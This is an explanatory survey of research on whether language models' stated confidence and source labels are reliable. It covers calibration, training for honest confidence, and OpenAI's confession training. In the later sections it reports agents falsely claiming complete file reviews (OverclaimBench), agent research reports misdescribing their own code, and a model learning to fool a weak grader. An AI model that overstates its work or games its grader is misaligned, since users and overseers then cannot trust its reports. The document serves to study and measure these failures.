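The results may conflict partly because stated confidence tracks correctness better in stronger models. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model in each family had a lower (better) Brier score than the smaller one. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its lowest reasoning setting and 0.117 on the standard one, but the highest setting was no better, at 0.121. Higher accuracy may explain some of this improvement, since it lowers the Brier score on its own. Lee found that average overconfidence fell from 60 percentage points for GPT-4o to one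 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later.

Model strength can't be the main explanation for differences in calibration, because the same model can be among the best on one test and worse than a much weaker model on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example. It tied for the best score in ConfidenceBench but was overconfident in both Lee's and Sánchez's tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared it with a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 300 questions. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE, was about twice as large (0.248 compared with 0.125).

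### Questions that look answerable

Mason and Anand's models were most confident about made-up things that sounded real, and less confident about plainly unanswerable questions. The stronger models in ConfidenceBench likewise tended to state 25% on questions like the one about the kiosk. If anything, they were too cautious, since they picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. Overconfidence seems to come mainly from questions that look answerable but aren't, or whose obvious answer is wrong, as with the formal teenager.

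TriviaQA provides little evidence about the first problem, because its questions are about real things and have answers. A firm's own questions may be different. For example, someone might ask a model about the notice period in a 2024 amendment when the parties never signed one. Mason and Anand's models gave confident wrong answers to questions of this kind.

Training a model to state better confidence may not make that confidence reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer correctly. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. On other subjects, they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer, which doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

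### The share of wrong answers

Stated confidence also seems to vary less than accuracy, so the same model can look underconfident on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested this by having four models recommend items from several catalogs and rate their own confidence, counting any recommendation that wasn't in the catalog as an error. All four models were underconfident about films, where between 0.6% and 2.7% of recommendations were errors, and overconfident about toys, where between 49% and 61% were. One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even a family of models that tends to be underconfident elsewhere can become overconfident when it is wrong about half the time.

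The same pattern appears when the results so far are set against flat forecasts.

| Model and test | Share right | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, trivia | 92% | 0.049 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek Flash, trivia | 91% | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ConfidenceBench | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1, placement decisions | 53% | 0.253 | 0.249 |
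| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 10% | 0.351 | 0.093 |

Stated confidence beats the flat forecast on the three easier tests, roughly ties with it when the model is right about half the time, and does far worse on the conjectures. Five results from different models and tasks can't establish a rule, and the flat forecast relies on hindsight. Still, a firm should be wary of assuming that a good result on easy questions will hold on hard ones, where there are more errors to catch.

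### Wording

Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the request for confidence. They first asked for the probability that the answer was true, then reworded the request, and then asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed 80%, a threshold that a firm might use to decide which answers to accept.

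That is four to nine answers out of 99. The models made only eight or nine errors each, so a seemingly harmless change in wording could alter almost as many decisions as there were errors to catch. The wording affected the ranking much less. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one version and 0.909 with the other, while the reworded request raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. Changes of this size matter to anyone who uses a fixed threshold, but they are far too small to explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.3.

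Changing the confidence scale might matter more. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 questions with a confidence scale from 1 to 10, and its confidence tracked correctness at least as well as that of the other seven models in the study. On 12 other factual questions, with a scale from 0 to 100, it stated 100 eleven times and 95 once, but got eight right. A rule that sent every answer with stated confidence below 80 to a human would have caught none of its errors. The questions changed along with the scale, so the results can't show which caused the difference.

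### Faulty answer keys

When an answer key or scoring program is wrong, a confident right answer can count as a confident error, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every trivia answer that their automatic scoring had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 supposed errors were right, as were three of Sonnet's 12. Each model also had one supposed error on the same question, whose answer is disputed. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly answered eight. On the biographies, they overturned 15 of the 20 contradictions that Sonnet had reported. In Oliveira's study, the scoring program marked a correct list of Nobel laureates wrong because it included a middle initial.

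Mason and Anand had a worse version of this problem. Their first scoring program was right only 68.8% of the time, partly because it didn't count "not a real syndrome" as a good answer. They replaced it with text matching and judgments by Qwen3 4B, one of the models under test. Mason then reviewed 80 random items and agreed with the new scores on 75.

Hand-checking can also introduce bias. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so wrong answers that the key accepted still count as correct, and their AUROC figures may be somewhat too high. Faulty keys matter most when errors are rare. Five doubtful cases out of 14 can change the result of a trivia test, but five would hardly matter in a test where a model gets hundreds of answers wrong. Faulty keys don't explain Lee's results, because the three writers gave their ages when they handed in their answers.

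## What the stated number reflects and what training changes

When a model answers "60 days" and adds "90%", the 90% could be its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It could also mean that the model would answer "60 days" nine times out of ten. It could reflect how likely the model is to keep the answer when given the chance to withdraw it. Or it could just be a number that people usually put after an answer like that.

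Researchers can distinguish whether an answer is stable, whether the model stands by it, and whether it is correct, because these don't always coincide. For example, a model that misreads a clause the same way every time gives the same wrong answer each time and may well stand by it.

### Numbers that hardly depend on the answer

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated close to maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions and answered 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence seems habitual, since it barely changes from one answer to the next. Cacioli cites Seo and colleagues (2026), who identify stated confidence that doesn't depend on the answer as a main cause of overconfidence.

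*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes a similar problem from earlier research, in which a model gives answer A with 100% confidence and, when asked again, gives answer B with 95%. The two numbers can't both be right, and a model that reported how stable its answer was wouldn't give either.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, though, because the stronger models in the trivia tests gave lower confidence for most of their wrong answers.

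### Answer, rate, then keep or withdraw

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests whether a model's stated confidence follows its readiness to commit to an answer. Its author, Kumaran of Google DeepMind, first had each model answer a question and then, in a separate call, rate how likely the answer was to be right. In a third call, the model saw the question and its answer, but not the rating, and chose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For this choice, Kumaran told the model to be cautious and warned it that some questions had no correct option. The earlier calls did not mention the choice, so the model could not have picked a rating to match it.

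Kumaran also recorded token probabilities. Each multiple-choice answer was a single token, so its token probability is the probability the model gave the option it chose. The table shows results for a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each signal has one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model kept from those it withdrew.

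| Model | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: kept or withdrawn | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: kept or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right only slightly better than guessing, but it predicted the model's later choice fairly well. Token probability predicted the choice better for two models and correctness better for the other two. Across these questions and a set of harder ones, the median gap between the AUROC for predicting the choice and the AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.13 for stated confidence and about 0.02 for token probability.

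The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about commitment, because it could also arise if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withdrew every answer below some cut-off. Stated confidence would then predict withdrawals almost perfectly and correctness only moderately. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model withdrew an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49).

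That result counts against the noisy-estimate explanation, but only on the assumption that token probability is a good proxy for the model's evidence. It also can't distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that the answer is right. Someone who wrongly believes that the notice period is 60 days will both state high confidence and stand by the answer. Users have little reason to care which of the two the number reflects, since neither means that the answer is right.

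Kumaran found the same result in Gemma 4's internal activity. A simple classifier read this activity just after the model answered, before any mention of withdrawing the answer. It predicted whether the model would later withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar classifier trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran then isolated the pattern of activity that went with low stated confidence but not with low token probability. Adding this pattern while the model was choosing made it withdraw more answers, so the link between stated confidence and withdrawal is probably more than a coincidence.

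Stated confidence also tracked commitment more closely than correctness in models that reason at length before they answer. Kumaran tested four of them on four sets of questions, and stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations.

The choice to withdraw an answer carries some information about whether it is correct. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withdrew 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. Its accuracy was 64% over all the questions, and works out to about 80% for the answers it kept. A firm that used only those answers would lose nearly two-thirds of the right ones, and about one in five of the answers it used would still be wrong. GPT-4o also withdrew far fewer answers, 35% instead of 72%, when Kumaran took the cautious language out of the instructions.

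### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If stated confidence isn't mainly about correctness, developers could try to train it to be. Yax and colleagues looked at what ten small open models learn from such training. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read off the exact probability that a model gives each option. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it puts on the right option, and its consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are:

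consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ logarithm of the number of options)

Entropy again measures spread, so consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. Suppose it puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

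When Yax and colleagues asked the untrained models to state their chance of being right, the answers had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering, and read the prediction from the model's internal activity through a small added component instead of asking for a number in words. The correlation rose to 0.73, but some of the gain may come from the change in how they read the prediction.

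The improvement depended heavily on the subject. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on some medical topics and tested it on others. Its estimates correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high estimates for many questions that it almost always got wrong, and its estimates never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing. In arithmetic, where the test problems were similar to the training problems, estimates correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their estimates again correlated more with consistency than with accuracy.

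Yax and colleagues suggest that training teaches a model how well it tends to do on familiar questions, much as an outside observer could learn this from its test results. On unfamiliar questions, they suggest, the model can only report how concentrated its beliefs are. Since the text that models learn from contains errors, those beliefs may be as concentrated on a false answer as on a true one.

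Training a model's stated confidence to match the consistency of its answers misses errors that the model makes every time. Suppose a model has seen many contracts with 60 days' notice and always answers "60 days", even for a contract that requires 90. Its stated confidence will be high because its answer is consistent. Training on similar contracts with the correct answers might lower that confidence, but the improvement would then come from the correct answers, not from measuring consistency.

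These were small models answering factual questions without reasoning, and the training left them unable to answer questions. Larger models that state their confidence in words may learn something different.

### Token probability and sampling agreement

Developers can also measure a model's confidence by token probability, without asking the model to state it. The model computes this probability anyway, but many vendors don't make it available. In Kumaran's tests on models that answered without reasoning, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all eight combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80.

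However, the raw probabilities were much too high. Kumaran had to flatten them, using a separate set of questions with known answers, before they matched how often the models were right.

Token probability can show that a model split its probability between two options, but it can't reveal an error if the model put nearly all its probability on the wrong one. It is also harder to interpret for longer answers, because when there are several good ways to say the same thing, each wording gets only part of the probability.

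Token probability also works less well for reasoning models. By the time such a model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the final token is close to certain. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem by measuring the probabilities near the end of the reasoning in some tests and just after it in others. Even so, stated confidence identified right answers better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. For Gemini 3 Flash, token probability did better on the two easier sets of questions and stated confidence did better on the two harder ones.

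Sampling agreement requires no access to the model's internals, only the patience to ask the same question many times. Podolak and Verma used a version called semantic entropy. They collected ten answers to each question, had another model group the ones that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group × log₂ of that share)

In Podolak and Verma's example, a model is asked several times where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born. It answers "Cambridge" five times and "London" twice, which gives an entropy of 0.86. Babbage was born in London, so the disagreement is a useful warning. But the entropy is zero when all the answers agree, so if the model had answered "Cambridge" all seven times, there would have been no warning.

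On 270 questions in facts and mathematics, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for DeepSeek R1-32B. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when it answered without reasoning. Agreement among sampled answers, which semantic entropy measures, can therefore be a much better guide than a percentage stated without reasoning, but it requires generating roughly fourteen times as much text.

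This method depends heavily on how often the model repeats the same error. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. It was right every time on 963 questions, wrong every time on 729, and had mixed results on only 308. Sampling would reveal an error on one of the 729 questions if the model's wrong answers differed, but would make the error look like knowledge if the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

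Cacioli reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but that figure comes from counting how many of them were right. A user without the answer key can only count how many agree with each other, and will do worse.

Measures of a model's internal confidence can also disagree with each other. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the same written reasoning in three ways. For the open model QwQ-32B on very hard questions, the average score was 0.61 from token probabilities, 0.82 from internal activity and 0.70 from repeated sampling. These scores aren't strictly comparable, since each method has its own scale. But the sampling score was only slightly higher, at 0.79, on competition mathematics, where the model got 87% of questions right, compared with 11% of the very hard ones. Gani and colleagues measured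 agreement between samples on steps in the reasoning, not on final answers, so the model may have been repeating plausible steps that didn't lead to a correct answer.

### What longer reasoning does

Podolak and Verma also tested whether reasoning improves stated confidence. They made DeepSeek R1-32B keep reasoning by adding "Wait," whenever it would have stopped early. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens, and to 0.88 with the longest reasoning. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised it from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain that improvement.

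One proposed explanation is that the model was sampling its own answers as it reasoned. For example, it would consider Cambridge, then London, then Cambridge again, and state a number that reflected how much its answer had changed. A separate model that read only the reasoning could predict similar confidence levels, which supports this explanation. If so, confidence stated after reasoning mostly measures how stable the answer was, and would miss an error if the model never considered an alternative.

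Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no internal sense of its confidence until it has reasoned. That seems too strong as a general claim. In Cacioli's tests on Gemma 3 4B, a classifier that read the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 without any reasoning, while stated confidence reached only 0.55. At least in that model, the internal activity contained information that the stated number didn't reflect.

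*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning made models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. The study tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Podolak and Verma found the largest gains when a model went from no reasoning to a little, whereas Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high amounts. The studies also measured different things. Stated confidence can become better at ranking answers while remaining much too high. Even after reasoning, DeepSeek R1-32B's average stated confidence in its wrong answers was about 80%.

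Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a model looked for flaws in the reasoning and stated its confidence again. In one example, the model dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, then lowered its confidence to 20% on the second pass. The correct year was 1969. The second pass improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An instruction to find flaws may lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would improve an overconfident model's calibration without helping anyone find its errors.

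### Why guessing pays

The way developers grade models gives little credit for expressing doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, considers tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plainer account of the same argument, uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know".

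Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests behind popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Penalties for errors would change this. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (k + 1). With a one-point penalty, guessing is worthwhile only if p is above 50%, and with a nine-point penalty, only if p is above 90%. This grading trains a model to express uncertainty when its chance of being right is too low, but doesn't require it to state how confident it is when it answers.

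### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers can reward the number itself by using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is best on average when the model states the true probability. The general proof takes two lines. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by choosing q, and the first is smallest when q = p.

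Damani and colleagues at MIT trained a model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gets one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If that confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the reward still favors the answer most likely to be right.

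Not every proper scoring rule works here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that because the logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. For example, a model might have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the penalty is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. Under the Brier version, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09, and the deliberately wrong answer still gets zero.

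It is less clear how much this loophole matters in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that a model could exploit but did not show concrete evidence that models exploited them on practical datasets. It also credits them with the first successful use of reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) to teach reasoning and calibration together. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same combined reward and also draws on the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

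A model may report its confidence honestly and still give an uninformative number, as when it can do no better than state its average accuracy every time. The reward also depends on knowing which answers are right, so developers can use it only on questions with an answer key or a reliable checker.

Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B went wrong. Cacioli gave the model examples of trivia answers with the confidence it should state, based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right, rather than using a scoring rule as the reward. The preregistered plan used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and the model learned to state high confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

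Cacioli then added the questions that the model usually got wrong, a change not in the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control version trained on shuffled confidence values stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the values themselves.

But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95%, and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. A stated 95% multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 3.4, which is useful, but 95% is much too high as a probability. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell from 57% to 50%. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the AUROC was only 0.616.

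### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give a different kind of self-report, in which the model explains how it fell short of its instructions. After the model answers, a further message prompts it for a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

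During training, a separate model scores the language model's report on its own answer for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the language model loses no reward by admitting that it took a shortcut. In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The language model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right, and it admitted in its report that it had not met the requirement.

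On tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. On that reading, the model failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions half the time, and to 44% if it did so a tenth of the time. A firm would need to know how often the model breaks its instructions before treating a report with no confession as reassuring.

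OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, and their true quality fell. The same grader scored the model's reports, but these became more honest, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for the report. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data, and it isn't clear that the effect would survive more training. The method also doesn't require anyone to know whether a report is true, so it's unclear what the grader is rewarding.

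In almost all the failures the model did not confess to, the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. A model trained this way might report that it never opened the 2024 amendment, but it probably wouldn't report misreading a clause.

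## What the labels verified, inferred and unknown assert, and how often they are true

A claim label describes how the model arrived at a claim, so a single label can be true or false. If a model marks the notice period "verified", someone with a record of its actions could find out whether it checked. A single stated confidence of 90% is harder to fault, because even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong. Few researchers have checked labels against records of what the model did. The largest relevant study compared AI agents' reports of reviewing a set of files with logs of the files they had opened, and more than half of their claims to have reviewed every file were false.

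### What would make each label false

"Verified" means that the model checked the claim against something and the claim passed. The label is false if the model made no check or checked something else, or if the check contradicted the claim or settled nothing. Some writers use the word for the check alone, whatever its result. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026), a framework for researchers who use language models, counts verification as complete even when it establishes that a claim lacks support. Most readers of the contract answer, however, would assume that the claim had passed.

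"Inferred" describes a relation between a claim and other claims. In an example from *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a medical agent reports a blood pressure of 120/80 and says this suggests a low cardiovascular risk. Calling the low risk "inferred" could mean that the reading supports it, or that the model actually arrived at it from the reading. A doctor can judge from the reading whether it supports the conclusion, but how the model arrived at the conclusion depends on its internal computation. In the contract answer, readers can't check either meaning, because the model doesn't name the facts from which it inferred the Dublin address.

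"Unknown" means that the model lacks grounds for an answer, but it doesn't specify where the model looked. If a model writes that it is unknown whether the 2024 amendment changed the notice period, the label could mean that the files don't settle the question, that the model searched and found nothing, or that it never opened the amendment. If the amendment is in the folder and sets a new notice period, the first meaning is false, but the other two may be true. A model can also have grounds that it doesn't report, as GPT-5 did in Nie's test of dated facts.

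A "verified" label can be false even when the claim is true, for example if the model correctly guessed that a contract requires 60 days' notice but never opened the file. The label can also be true when the claim is false. The model might have found "60 days" in the contract, while an amendment missing from the folder had raised the period to 90.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 research reports written by AI agents, along with the code behind them, and found true results with false descriptions. Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 cases, but eight of those reports were inconsistent with the code in some other way. One report credited an improvement to a particular statistical technique when the code used a different one. By reading the code, the researchers found at least one mismatch in 28 of the 96 reports. They couldn't reproduce the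 numbers in the other 63 reports, but those numbers weren't necessarily false, because missing data and broken files often kept the code from running.

An answer key can therefore show whether a claim is true but not whether its label is accurate. The answer's wording doesn't show whether the label is accurate either, because a model can produce equally plausible text whether it read the information in a document or recalled it from training (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, 2026). *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) warns that even labels a program computes by fixed rules don't establish that a claim is correct or that its source supports it.

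### The "Reality Filter" prompt

Social media users have widely shared the "Reality Filter", a prompt that people paste into ChatGPT's settings to stop it from presenting guesses as facts. It instructs the model to write "I cannot verify this" when it can't verify something directly, and to begin unverified sentences with [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified]. If the model breaks these rules, it is supposed to admit that it made an unverified claim.

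The prompt has no label for verified claims, so readers will take any unlabeled sentence as verified. If the model omits the label from an unverified claim, readers will wrongly believe that the model checked it.

The instruction about verifying "directly" is also hard to follow. A model without search or files can't check anything outside itself, so if it followed the instruction strictly, it would label nearly every factual sentence. The labels would then be true but wouldn't help readers find the errors. If the model leaves some sentences unlabeled, it must be using another standard, perhaps how familiar the claim seems. Another rule requires the model to label the entire response if any part is unverified, so one doubtful sentence puts the same warning on nine sound ones.

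There appears to be no controlled test of the Reality Filter. The website mythos.one reports that a similar prompt led to a "94% reduction in false factual claims" and no more fake citations. These figures come from the writer's own use, and the writer doesn't say how many claims they checked or how. *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter* criticizes the filter but concedes, also without a test, that it works "sometimes".

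A useful test would ask a model the same questions with and without the prompt, check every claim, and count the labels on true and false claims separately. If the test counted only unlabeled false claims, a model that labeled everything would make the prompt look perfect.

The closest controlled evidence comes from Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave agents tools, such as web search and a program that runs code, and inserted plausible errors into the results. They measured how often the agents used the false information in their final answers. They also tried adding instructions to the prompt with six models.

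| Added instruction | Used false search result | Used false code result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer | 72.0% | 38.6% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool use | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The instruction to report conflicts, the one most like the Reality Filter, helped least. The table can't show whether the agents disclosed more conflicts while still using the false result. But it gives some reason to think that asking a model to check its claims helps more than asking it to describe them.

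### Labels for where an answer came from

Very few studies score a model's own labels for the source of a claim, and the closest ones use much simpler material than a contract. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from a user's. The user supplied both words in some word pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. The models then had to identify who had supplied the second word.

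When asked straight away whose words they were, the models recognized their own every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly attributed 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%. In runs without feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the user's, so they leaned towards attributing words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 such runs.

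A model with the same bias could guess a notice period early in a long conversation and later attribute it to the user. But single words unrelated to a task may be unusually easy to confuse, and newer models may do better.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested a claim closer to the "verified" label. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that it uses to write the next words. The researchers altered these stored results after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

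Removing the stored document, or replacing it with an irrelevant one, never changed the model's report, even though the model could quote the replacement. The researchers then copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run that had the same words but a different document. In every case they counted, the model gave the other run's source report. In these models, the report seems to depend on results stored while answering, not on rereading the document. Asking "did you get that from the contract?" may therefore not prompt a model to check the contract.

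The study provides less evidence about how often source reports are true. Afendulev and colleagues counted only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected source. The questions were easy, and 92% to 100% of runs qualified in most conditions. But the expected source depended on the document the model saw, not on what it used. If the document named Paris as the capital, the expected report was "from the document", although the model could have answered from memory.

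In ordinary use, chatbots rarely give people a source they can open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed about 369,000 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a user reply. In 31.9%, the chatbot referred to research, experts, a report or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a web address, although the saved conversations may have lost some sources that users saw on screen. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the attributions were true, and most would have given a reader little to check.

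### OverclaimBench

The best evidence on reports of checking comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). Its test, OverclaimBench, measures overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's record shows it did not do. No one has to judge whether the agent meant to mislead.

Smyth and colleagues gave agents five file-review tasks:

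- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

Each set contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The agents were prompted to explain what their review had covered and were not pressured to hide anything.

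Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every set of files fit in each proprietary model's context window.

Run logs showed that agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those (80.4%), the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

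| Files opened | What the agent reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Not assessed | 366 | 32.4% |
| Some | Admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |
| Some | Did not mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Some | Claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Some of the false claims were far from the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payment files, reported reading all 221, and added that this was "not a sample". One of the 46 files it hadn't opened contained the only defect it missed.

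A report could leave out the gap and still be accurate word for word. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had compiled 85 of them without ever opening them to read.

### How often a claim of completeness was true

A user who receives a report of a complete review wants to know how likely it is to be true. Smyth and colleagues don't give that figure, because they didn't count how many of the 366 complete runs claimed to be complete. But their results set an upper limit. If all 366 made the claim, there were 366 true claims and 409 false ones, so the share of true claims was:

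366 ÷ (366 + 409) = 47%

If fewer of the complete runs made the claim, the share was lower.

The likelihood ratio for a claim of completeness is at most 1.9, because 52.8% of incomplete runs made the claim and no more than 100% of complete runs could have. Before reading the report, a user could put the chance of a complete review at 32%, and a claim of completeness would raise it to 47% at most.

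| Model | Runs | All files opened | False claims of completeness | Misleading share of incomplete runs | Claims of completeness that were true, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 48 | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 36 | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 39 | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 44 | 96% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 28 | 90% | 39% |
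| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 34 | 95% | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 8 | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 22 | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 31 | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 35 | 67% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 42 | 85% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 42 | 82% | 51% |

Grok-4.6 has the highest limit only because it rarely claimed completeness outright. It opened every file in 18 of its 100 runs, and in 54 it did not mention that it had left files unopened.

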